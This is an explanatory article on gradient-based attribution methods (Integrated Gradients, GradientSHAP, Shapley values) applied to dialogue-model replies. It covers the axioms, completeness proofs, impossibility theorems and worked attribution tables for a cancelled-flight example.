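# Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP for explaining the replies of dialogue models

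## How a dialogue model writes a reply, and what an attribution claims

Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP are methods for explaining a neural network's output using gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. For a text model, both methods give each word or piece of a word in the input an attribution, a number that represents its share in the output. Researchers have used such methods mostly on classifiers, which produce one label per text. A dialogue model, the kind of system behind a chat assistant, writes a reply of many words and makes a new prediction for each one. Explaining a reply therefore requires choosing which prediction to explain and which text counts as the input.

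A short exchange shows most of the difficulties. A user writes "My flight was cancelled" and the model replies "Sorry about that". The dialogue history is everything the model receives before it replies. Here it is a single message, but in a working system it also includes earlier turns and any instructions or persona text.

### From text to probabilities

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for non-specialists (Barolo, 2026). Each token has an arbitrary ID number, which the model uses to look up an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Tokens that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings. Embeddings matter for attribution because one can raise a coordinate of an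 embedding by a hundredth and measure how the output changes, which is impossible with a token ID.

The layers of the network then transform these vectors according to context. In Barolo's example, "bank" starts with the same embedding in a sentence about a river and in one about a deposit, but the network turns it into very different vectors. Gradient-based attribution to tokens normally goes back to the starting embedding and gives one score for each of its coordinates. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a software library for attributing generated text, gives the example of "Explanation" split into "Expl" and "anation". Each part receives as many scores as the embedding has dimensions, so a reader who wants one number for the word needs a rule for combining them all.

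At the other end, the network produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are logits, real numbers that may be positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $u_k$ and dividing by the total:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example of this with a vocabulary of four words. After the text "So long and thanks for", logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability, about −0.81 for "all". A log-probability of zero would mean the token is certain, and lower values mean it is less likely.

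The target score, the single number that an attribution explains, can be either the logit or the log-probability, and the choice affects which words get credit. Adding 1 to all four logits leaves every probability unchanged, because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. So if a word in the history only raises all the logits equally, it gets credit when the target score is the logit of "all", but not when it is the log-probability.

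The program then chooses a token. It can always take the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding, but Jurafsky and Martin note that this produces generic and often repetitive text. Most systems instead draw a token at random according to the probabilities, often after adjusting how strongly these favour the top candidates. An attribution can help explain the probabilities, but not the random draw. If sampling yields "your" in the toy example, the input can explain why "your" had a 15% probability, but not why it was drawn instead of "all".

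The new token joins the text, and the model computes a new set of probabilities from the longer text, until it produces a token that marks the end. The tokens of the reply already in place at any step are the reply prefix. Write $x$ for the dialogue history, $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of a reply of $N$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ for the prefix before it. The probability of the whole reply is then the product of its next-token probabilities, which is also how Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, set it out for dialogue:

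$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In an invented example, a model replies "Sorry about that", where each word is one token and the end marker is ignored. "Sorry" has probability 0.2 after the user's message, "about" has probability 0.5 once "Sorry" is there, and "that" has probability 0.9 after "Sorry about". The reply then has probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, (−1.61) + (−0.69) + (−0.11) = −2.41, so one can explain either the log-probability of a single reply token or the total for the reply. The history may have had very little to do with the choice of "that", because after "Sorry about" the next word is almost determined whatever the user wrote.

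### Where the history sits

An encoder-decoder model, such as T5 or BART, processes the dialogue history with an encoder and generates the reply with a separate decoder. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, describe three attention modules in this design: one relates the input tokens to each other, one relates the output tokens to each other, and one connects output to input. A decoder-only model handles the history and reply as one sequence, with a single attention module for all of these relations. Zhang and colleagues say this design is now dominant, but they attribute the shift more to the success of the GPT models than to any lack of capability in encoder-decoder models.

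Attention updates the vector at one position with a weighted sum of information from other positions. In causal attention, that sum covers only the token itself and the tokens before it (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*, transformer chapter). The vector for "flight" therefore contains no information from "cancelled", while the vector at the end of the message can include information from all four words.

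With an encoder-decoder model, an analyst can score the history alone or the history together with the reply prefix, and the library of Sarti and colleagues has a setting for this. They recommend including the prefix in most cases, since recent reply tokens can drive a prediction such as when to stop, but they consider the history alone useful for matching source words to output words. With a decoder-only model, the history and the reply prefix form a single sequence, and the credit is divided among the tokens of both. When the model predicts "about", the word "Sorry" in its own reply may well receive more credit than "cancelled" in the user's message.

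The model's input can also be much longer than the user thinks. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a chat system adds a system prompt, a text with instructions on role and tone, before the user's message without showing it to the user, along with markers for who is speaking. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long. The attribution would then be divided among all of this text as well as the four words about a cancelled flight.

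### Rates and shares

A gradient is a local rate of change. Suppose that raising one coordinate of the embedding of "cancelled" by 0.01 lifts the log-probability of "Sorry" from −1.61 to −1.59. The rate is 0.02 divided by 0.01, or 2 per unit, and the gradient is the list of such rates for all coordinates. It describes the effect of small changes to this input, so it may not predict what would have happened without the word "cancelled".

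An attribution makes a stronger claim than a rate does, because it gives each input word a share of the change in the output. Suppose the log-probability of "Sorry" is −1.61 with the user's message and −5.61 with a blank reference input, called the baseline. The difference is 4.0, and an attribution might assign 2.6 of it to "cancelled", 0.9 to "flight", 0.4 to "My" and 0.1 to "was". Methods differ in how they compute these shares from rates. Gradient × input multiplies the rates at the real input by the embedding, Integrated Gradients averages the rates along a path from the baseline to the real input, and GradientSHAP averages them over randomly drawn baselines and points. Whether the shares add up to 4.0 depends on the method.

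Inferring a token's share of the target score from the score's rate of change can go wrong, just as a parked car's speedometer reads zero however far the car has travelled. When the score has levelled off, a condition usually called saturation, small changes to a token hardly move the score and the gradient is close to zero, although the prediction might be quite different without that token.

Even a method that handled saturation perfectly would have to divide credit among words that act in combination. Perhaps "flight" and "cancelled" bring about an apology only when they appear together. Any division of the credit between them is then partly a convention. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on how to evaluate explanations, trace the use of heat maps over text to an assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others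 and that the parts contribute independently. They attribute this assumption to the literature and explicitly decline to endorse it.

Explaining a classifier's label for the user's four-word message would take one attribution score per word. For a generated sequence, Sarti and colleagues describe a table with a score for every input token at every output step. The running example has four history words and three reply words, so it needs twelve scores, plus three more for the influence of earlier reply words on later ones.

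### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution can convince readers without accurately describing how the model produced its reply. Suppose the table shows a high value for "cancelled" in the column for "Sorry". Most people would find that convincing, but the model may produce "Sorry" after almost any short message that starts with "My", because complaints in its training data often started that way. The accurate attribution would then favour "My", and readers would probably take that for a fault in the method.

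Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because highlighted content words would coincide with correct answers, but the highlights would be unrelated to what the model had used. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the worst case to be a plausible but unfaithful explanation in a setting with legal consequences, such as when a judge consults a prediction of reoffending and believes the explanation that comes with it.

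Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should have no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This is a good argument against asking readers which heat map they prefer. It is weaker when an experimenter has built a dependence into the model or the data, and so knows the answer without judging how an explanation looks. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it must fail on some inputs, and it is more useful to ask how far one can rely on it for a particular model, task or kind of input.

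There is still no agreed measure of how faithful an explanation is. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on proxies instead, and since these rest on different assumptions, their results can vary with the task and the model.

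### Why dialogue is harder than translation

Much of the early work on attribution for generated text concerned machine translation, where it is roughly known which source word each translated word corresponds to. Sarti and colleagues print gradient × input scores for an English sentence, "The teacher loses her job", and a model's Dutch translation of it. For four of the five Dutch words, the English word with the highest score is the one a bilingual reader would pick: "teacher" for "leraar", "loses" for "verliest", "her" for "zijn", and "job" for "baan". The model mistranslated the pronoun, since "zijn" means "his", but the highest score still falls on "her". Readers can check the scores against the correspondences they expect, although agreement does not prove that the scores are faithful.

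"Sorry about that" can't be checked this way. "Sorry" responds to the whole message, "about" follows from "Sorry", and "that" refers to an event and doesn't correspond to any of the user's words. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) makes the general point that translation usually maps one word or phrase to another, whereas the relation between a message and a reply lies mostly beyond the word level. Tuan and colleagues illustrate this with the question "How are you today?" and the answer "Good. Thank you for asking." No word of the answer corresponds explicitly to a word of the question, but "Good" is clearly the part that responds to "How are you".

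Dialogue also permits more varied outputs than translation does. Zhao and Kawahara (2020), in *Multi-Referenced Training for Dialogue Response Generation*, compare Japanese translations of "I like cheese" with replies to it. The translations differ by a pronoun or a verb ending, while the replies include "Me too.", "I find it disgusting." and "What type of cheese?", which share neither words nor meaning.

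Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, tested what this looseness does to a model. They trained an English-to-German translation system on data that paired a growing fraction of the English sentences with random German ones. Trained on clean data, the system produced sentences at 98.9% of the reference length. The figure fell to 92.6% with three quarters of the pairs shuffled and to 74.0% with all of them shuffled, and the system used more common words. A dialogue system of the same design, trained on film scripts, reached 81.3%. Full shuffling removes every connection between source and target, which never happens in real conversation. The partial shuffles are therefore a fairer comparison, and their effect is milder. The experiment also used recurrent networks, which transformers have since largely replaced. It suggests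 that this looseness may be why those systems fell back on "I don't know" and "Me too", but Wei and colleagues claim only to have found one possible cause.

Stock replies of this kind are a problem for attribution, whatever their cause, because they fit many dialogue histories. "Sorry about that" would work equally well after "My train was cancelled" or "My concert was cancelled". If a method assigns almost nothing to "flight", the method may have missed something the model used, or the model may have hardly used the word. There is no word alignment to show which is the case.

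## What the mathematics guarantees

When there is no word alignment to check an attribution against, one can instead try to prove things about the method. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) took this approach in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced Integrated Gradients (IG). They could not think of an experiment that separated faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or from the effects of unnatural inputs, so they wrote down properties, or axioms, that an attribution ought to have and looked for a method that met them all. IG does, though one of the proofs needed a small repair. But the axioms mostly concern how credit adds up, which reveals little about how the model would respond to a different input.

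### The three formulas

The formulas below add up the coordinates of each embedding to give one score per token. The open-source library Captum can also combine coordinates into a single score, as Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*.

Suppose the input has $n$ tokens and each embedding has $d$ coordinates. Write $x_{ij}$ for coordinate $j$ of the embedding of token $i$, and $x$ for all of these numbers together. $F(x)$ is the target score, for example the log-probability of "Sorry", and $\partial F(x)/\partial x_{ij}$ is the rate at which it changes when that one coordinate increases. The gradient × input attribution of token $i$ is then

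$$A^{\mathrm{GI}}_i(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

The idea comes from linear models, where people routinely multiply each coefficient by its input value to see what that input contributed. In a deep network the gradient takes the place of the coefficient.

IG adds a baseline $x'$, which has an embedding for every token position, and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that marks a position on the straight path from baseline to input:

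$$A^{\mathrm{IG}}_i(x,x')=\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_{ij}-x'_{ij})\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the average gradient along the path. A computer approximates it with $m$ evenly spaced points, the last of which is the real input:

$$A^{\mathrm{IG}}_i(x,x')\approx\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_{ij}-x'_{ij})\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

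With $m=1$ and a baseline of zeros, the formula uses only the gradient at $x$, and the difference $x_{ij}-x'_{ij}$ equals $x_{ij}$. The formula therefore reduces to gradient × input, which is the crudest approximation to IG with a zero baseline.

GradientSHAP draws its baselines and its points on the path at random. In draw $r$ out of $R$, it picks a baseline $b^{(r)}$ from a distribution that the user supplies and a position $\alpha_r$ uniformly between 0 and 1:

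$$A^{\mathrm{GS}}_i(x)=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big(x_{ij}-b^{(r)}_{ij}\big)\,\frac{\partial F\big(b^{(r)}+\alpha_r(x-b^{(r)})\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

Captum's implementation can also add random noise to the input before each draw, but adds none by default. If every draw uses the same baseline $x'$ and there is no noise, each term is a random sample of the quantity that IG integrates, so the average approaches the IG attribution as $R$ grows.

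### A function that levels off

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with gradients using a function of a single number, $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$. It equals $x$ up to $x=1$ and then saturates, staying at 1. If the real input is $x=2$, the score is 1 and the gradient is 0. How often real networks behave this way has to be measured.

Gradient × input gives $2\times 0=0$. Multiplying by $x$ implicitly compares the input with a baseline of zero, and $f(2)-f(0)=1$. The attribution misses this entire change, so completeness fails.

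IG with baseline 0 follows the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5, and the attribution is $2\times 0.5=1$. This equals $f(2)-f(0)$, as completeness requires. With baseline 1.5, the path lies entirely on the flat part, and the attribution is $0.5\times 0=0$. Completeness holds here too, because $f(2)-f(1.5)=1-1=0$. IG thus gives 1 and 0 for the same model and input, and each correctly accounts for the difference in score from its own baseline.

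If GradientSHAP draws the baselines 0 and 2 with equal probability, its long-run average is 0.5. Draws with baseline 0 average 1, by the same calculation as for IG, and draws with baseline 2 are always 0 because the input equals the baseline. The score is 1 at the input and averages 0.5 over the two baselines. The difference is $1-0.5=0.5$, so completeness holds relative to the average baseline score.

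The methods approach these values with enough computation. With evenly spaced points, IG from baseline 0 gives 0 with one gradient, 0.67 with three and 0.95 with 21. GradientSHAP is noisier. With baseline 0 alone, each draw yields either 2 or 0, so an average of five draws, which is Captum's default, may be 0.8 or 1.2 but cannot be 1. With baselines 0 and 2, all five draws are zero about 24% of the time, in which case a user who ran the method once might conclude that the input made no difference.

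### The axioms and the proof of completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues state their axioms for features, which here are single coordinates of embeddings:

- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature has a nonzero attribution. A second part, often called the dummy axiom, requires an attribution of zero for any feature on which the function does not depend.
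- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function have the same attributions, however they are built internally.
- Completeness: the attributions add up to $F(x)-F(x')$.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the function, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, their attributions are equal.

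Gradient × input violates completeness and the first part of sensitivity, as the worked function shows, but it satisfies the other properties listed. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation violate implementation invariance. Both send the score back through the network layer by layer, using modified rules instead of true gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that give the same output for every input but receive different attributions under each method.

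Two language models might give identical probabilities for every possible text and still not be the same function, because they can differ at the points between embeddings, where no token lies. IG computes gradients at such points, so it could assign the two models different attributions without violating implementation invariance.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $g(\alpha)=F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)$ be the target score at position $\alpha$ on the path, so that $g(0)=F(x')$ and $g(1)=F(x)$. By the chain rule, the rate of change of $g$ is

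$$g'(\alpha)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_{ij}-x'_{ij})\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1, term by term, gives the sum of the IG attributions. Integrating the left-hand side gives $g(1)-g(0)$. Therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}A^{\mathrm{IG}}_i(x,x')=F(x)-F(x')$$

This argument requires adding up the contributions of each token's embedding coordinates. If a token has two coordinates with contributions of 3 and −1, its score is their sum, 2. Using the length of that vector instead, about 3.2, would make the total wrong. The argument holds regardless of what the tokens mean or whether the points along the path correspond to any text.

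Sundararajan and colleagues assume only that $F$ is differentiable almost everywhere, which does not guarantee completeness, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, citing work by Lerma and Lucas. The path from baseline to input may lie entirely within the set of points where $F$ has no gradient. For example, $F=\max(x_1,x_2)$ has no gradient anywhere on the path from baseline $(0,0)$ to input $(1,1)$. Completeness does hold if $F$ is continuously differentiable, or if its rate of change is bounded and it has a gradient at almost every point of every straight path. The problem therefore matters mainly for networks with kinks, such as those with ReLU units, which compute $\max(0,z)$.

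The proof provides a check on the numerical work. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference in score and using more steps if the two don't roughly agree. They usually needed 20 to 300 steps to get within 5%, but 100 to 1,000 for a translation model, because that network was highly nonlinear. Passing the check means only that the total is about right, since errors in individual tokens can cancel out.

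Sundararajan and colleagues also argue that IG is the natural choice among methods that integrate gradients along a path. All such methods satisfy completeness, but among those that use a single path, only the straight line always preserves symmetry. The restriction to a single path matters because averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also satisfy all the axioms.

### GradientSHAP and Shapley values

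The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. For attribution, the players are features. One switches them from absent to present one at a time, records how much the score changes at each switch, and averages over all possible orders. If $M$ is the set of features and $v(T)$ is the score when only those in the subset $T$ are present, the share of feature $i$ is

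$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq M\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(|M|-|T|-1)!}{|M|!}\,\big(v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\big)$$

where $|T|$ is the number of features in $T$, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $T$ come before $i$.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brings several attribution methods together under the name SHAP and proves that only the Shapley value satisfies local accuracy (the attributions account for the prediction), missingness (an absent feature has no attribution) and consistency (if a model changes so that a feature's contribution stays the same or grows, whatever the other features are, the feature's attribution does not fall). But this uniqueness theorem assumes a given rule for what "absent" means, and there are several reasonable rules.

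Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show how much the treatment of absent features matters. One rule takes their values from a baseline. Another averages the score over all data that agree with the input on the features present, and this conditional rule can credit features that the model doesn't use. In their example the model computes $y^2$ and never uses $x$, but the values $x=5$ and $y=5$ occur only together, and very rarely. At that input the conditional Shapley value splits the credit of about 22.5 equally between $x$ and $y$. They also trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. Seven of its ten features had no effect on its predictions, but the conditional rule gave them nonzero attributions, while the baseline rule gave them zero. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of Shapley values makes the uniqueness result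 meaningless as a reason for choosing one. This is a fair criticism of how people often cite the theorem, although it doesn't affect the proof.

GradientSHAP itself is closer to IG. Captum's documentation credits the implementation to SHAP's primary author, and Captum's *algorithms comparison matrix* describes the method as an approximation that uses expected gradients. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced expected gradients as the average of IG over baselines drawn from the training data:

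$$A^{\mathrm{EG}}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{b\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_{ij}-b_{ij})\,\frac{\partial F\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, $D$ is the distribution of baselines and $U(0,1)$ is the uniform distribution. GradientSHAP without noise estimates exactly this quantity.

Erion and colleagues used sampling because they wanted to penalise undesirable attributions during training, and computing a full integral for every example was too slow. A single random draw per example was enough because the errors averaged out over many examples. This doesn't work for someone explaining a single reply, who has no other examples to average over. Erion and colleagues also wanted to avoid an arbitrary baseline. If the baseline is a black image, for instance, black pixels can never receive credit, because their difference from the baseline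 is zero. Averaging over data reduces this problem, but $D$ is still a choice, and in the worked function, adding 2 to the possible baselines halved the attribution.

Their evidence that expected gradients improves on IG comes from 18 benchmark scores on synthetic, non-language data with correlated features. Expected gradients scored higher than IG on 17 of them, but by small margins. A typical pair of scores was 3.73 against 3.67. Both methods scored far higher than plain gradients, at 0.10, and random attributions, at 0.03.

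The worked function has only one feature, which must receive the entire difference under either method, so it can't be used to test whether GradientSHAP equals the Shapley value. With several features and a fixed baseline, the two agree if the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature. They also agree on a product such as $x_1x_2$ with a zero baseline, where both split the score equally between the two features. According to Captum's *attribution algorithms*, the approximation assumes that features are independent and that the explanation model is linear between the inputs and the baselines. If features are independent, the conditional rule is equivalent to drawing absent features from random baselines.

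Sundararajan and colleagues show that IG and the Shapley value can differ, using $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Along the straight path from baseline to input, $x_1$ is smaller, so only its gradient is nonzero, and IG assigns 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which one can switch the features from baseline to input. Whichever feature one switches second raises the minimum from 0 to 1, so each gets 0.5. Both answers satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective to prefer either. GradientSHAP with this baseline converges to the IG answer, so more samples would not bring it to the Shapley value.

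For text, another difference is that computing a token's Shapley value involves switching its entire embedding at once, while GradientSHAP moves all coordinates of all tokens together. Because tokens interact nonlinearly in a transformer, there is no general reason to expect GradientSHAP's results to be close to Shapley values.

### What the axioms leave open

Completeness constrains the attributions only after a baseline is chosen, so it can't help choose one. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method depends on assumptions about, for example, the baseline, the path or what it means for a feature to be absent. They propose a ten-item checklist to get authors to state their assumptions.

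Even with the baseline fixed, completeness imposes only one equation on the attributions of all the tokens. In the running example, the log-probability of "Sorry" was 4.0 higher with the user's message than with a blank baseline. A method that always divided the difference equally would assign 1.0 to each of "My", "flight", "was" and "cancelled". It would satisfy completeness, linearity, symmetry, implementation invariance and the first part of sensitivity. Only the dummy axiom rules it out, and that axiom applies only to tokens that have no effect on the function's output, which are rare in a transformer. Attributions can also be negative, so 10 for one word, −6 for another and 0 for the other two would also add up to 4.0.

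The $\min$ example shows how a ranking can mislead without breaking any axiom. IG gives $x_2$ an attribution of 0, but setting $x_2$ to its baseline value of 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0. Similarly, if the model apologised only when "cancelled" and "flight" were both present, "flight" could rank last even though deleting it would remove the apology. The Sensitivity axiom doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the input and baseline differ in a single feature.

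### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this kind of failure into a general result. They imagine a user who sees only the attribution and must decide between two hypotheses about the model, for example that the score rises or that it falls as one feature increases near its real value. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity (in the statistical sense, unrelated to the axiom) is the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models under consideration. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin achieves 0.5 on each. For any complete and linear method, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

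$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

so the two can never add up to more than 1, which guessing already achieves.

Completeness is defined here relative to the average score over a distribution of baselines, so the result covers IG, SHAP with random baselines, and expected gradients, and therefore GradientSHAP in the limit of many draws. The linearity condition requires only that, if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution is what it would receive from its own function alone.

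The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its real value and that some of the baseline distribution lies outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that behave in any specified way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this last condition, and they expect the same result for discrete inputs with more than a few values.

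The worked function shows how the proof works. At $x=2$ with baseline 0, the original $f$ is flat, the function $x/2$ is rising, and a third function, equal to $x$ up to 1.5 and to $3-x$ after that, is falling. All three go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete method must assign them the same attribution of 1. Conversely, a function that equals 1 everywhere behaves exactly like $f$ near the input but has an attribution of 0. With many features, one builds the model as a sum of single-feature functions, and linearity lets the same argument work for each feature separately.

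The theorem shows that completeness and linearity alone don't guarantee that strengthening a feature with a positive attribution would raise the score. That inference requires some further fact about the model. Because the theorem is about the worst case, it doesn't establish that IG is useless for any particular trained model. The two axioms are also compatible, since IG and SHAP satisfy both, although Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that they contradict each other.

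Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think the problem isn't confined to contrived models. In a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the true local direction in more than a quarter of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions revealed if the output was sensitive to a feature and in which direction the feature moved it. SHAP and IG performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no better than guessing on images. The networks were small and none processed text, so the experiments are weak evidence about dialogue models.

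Part of the disagreement is about what an attribution should measure. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is fully reliable for detecting the effect of a sufficiently small change, a task at which complete and linear methods can fail. In the worked function, the gradient of 0 correctly describes the effect of such a change, while the IG attribution of 1 correctly describes the difference from baseline 0. However, people who examine a reply usually want to know about larger changes, such as what would happen if the user had written "delayed" instead of "cancelled". The theorem can also apply to these changes, because it allows neighbourhoods of any size that exclude part of the baseline, and an extension covers groups of features, such as the coordinates of one embedding. Whether it covers a particular swap depends on the embeddings and the baseline. Completeness guarantees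 that the attributions sum to the exact difference in score between the entire input and the baseline, but running the model twice and subtracting gives the same number.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then designing a method to answer it. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) follow this advice in *Matryoshka Attribution* for the internal components of language models, such as attention heads. Their method learns to rank components by importance by minimising a loss that the user specifies. They argue that the theorem doesn't apply to it, partly because a ranking doesn't have to add up to a total. Even if they are right, the method could still be unfaithful, and their evidence comes from a benchmark on components, not on the words of a dialogue history.

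The simplest alternative is to run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough evaluations will detect whether a model with a limited rate of change responds to a feature. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 evaluations find an effect over 90% of the time without false alarms, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Testing whole words takes fewer runs than testing coordinates. For "My flight was cancelled", four extra runs would measure the effect of replacing each word on its own. Testing every combination of replaced and unreplaced words would take 16 runs, or more than a million for a 20-word message.

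## From one prediction to a whole reply

The paper that introduced IG also contains its first application to generated text. Sundararajan and colleagues ran the method on a neural translation system that turned "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren", and explained the probability of each German token separately. Their baseline set every English embedding to zero, apart from those of the start and end markers. IG attributed "und" mostly to "and", and "morgen" mostly to "morning". They printed only this example and remarked that the results make intuitive sense, which is weak evidence for the method. But researchers still usually treat each output token as a separate prediction and collect the attributions in a table.

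### Building the table

For a dialogue model the procedure is:

1. Fix a reply $y$ of $N$ tokens. The model does no more sampling after this.
2. Give the model the dialogue history $x$ followed by the reply, and note the probability of each reply token given everything before it. With causal attention a single run yields all $N$ probabilities, because no position receives information from later ones. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, a page of the library's documentation, warns that a single run can give slightly different logits from token-by-token generation.
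3. Choose a target score $F_t$ for each reply token, such as its log-probability.
4. Choose a baseline and compute an attribution to $F_t$ for every coordinate of every input embedding.
5. Add up the coordinates of each token to get $A_{i,t}$, the attribution of input token $i$ for reply token $t$.
6. Arrange these numbers in an attribution table, with a row for each input token and a column for each reply token.

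Suppose the target score is the log-probability and the baseline $x'$ replaces only the history, so that the reply prefix stays as it is. Completeness then holds in every column, and the whole table adds up to a meaningful number:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{i} A_{i,t}=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big[\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log P(y_t\mid x',y_{<t})\big]=\log P(y\mid x)-\log P(y\mid x')$$

The following figures for the cancelled flight are invented, and they replace the earlier ones. With the user's message, the log-probabilities of "Sorry", "about" and "that" are −1.0, −2.0 and −0.5. With a blank history they are −5.0, −2.6 and −0.9. The columns must therefore add up to 4.0, 0.6 and 0.4, and IG might divide these totals as follows:

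| | Sorry | about | that | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| flight | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| was | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| cancelled | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.0 |

The message raises the log-probability of the reply from −8.5 to −3.5, which makes the reply about 150 times as likely. Four fifths of the increase in log-probability comes from the reply's first word. A heat map that rescales every column to the same range would hide this, since "cancelled" would look about as important for "that" as for "Sorry". Printing the column totals avoids the problem.

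The last column can also mislead because positive and negative entries cancel. "Was" totals zero because it helps one reply word and hinders another. Cancellation matters much more in a table from Miglani and colleagues, who asked how the details in "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" affected the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". "Palm Coast" scored 1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. The city has the largest single score in the table, but its three scores add up to −0.07, so someone who saw only the total would conclude that it hardly mattered. Miglani and colleagues estimated these scores by sampling Shapley values, but sums of gradient-based scores can cancel in the same way.

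### The model's own reply or a human one

Step 1 works with any text. The fixed reply can be the one the model gave or one that a person wrote, such as the reference answer in a test set. Sarti and colleagues call the second option constrained attribution and suggest using it to compare minimal pairs or to find what in the input would support a desired output.

With a human reply, the attributions explain the probability the model gives that text, not why the model replies as it does. If the reference reply is "Which airline was it?", the model may give "Which" a probability of 0.001 and never produce it, but the table would still show attributions for it. From the second token on, the model would also be continuing a sentence it would not have started. Sarti and colleagues warn about this limitation when the supplied text differs greatly from what the model would naturally write. Human references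 in dialogue will often differ in this way, because many different replies suit the same message.

A reference reply is still the right choice for finding out why a model avoids a good answer, which requires scoring that answer, and for comparing two models on the same text. But explaining why a chat assistant said what it said requires scoring the reply that the user received.

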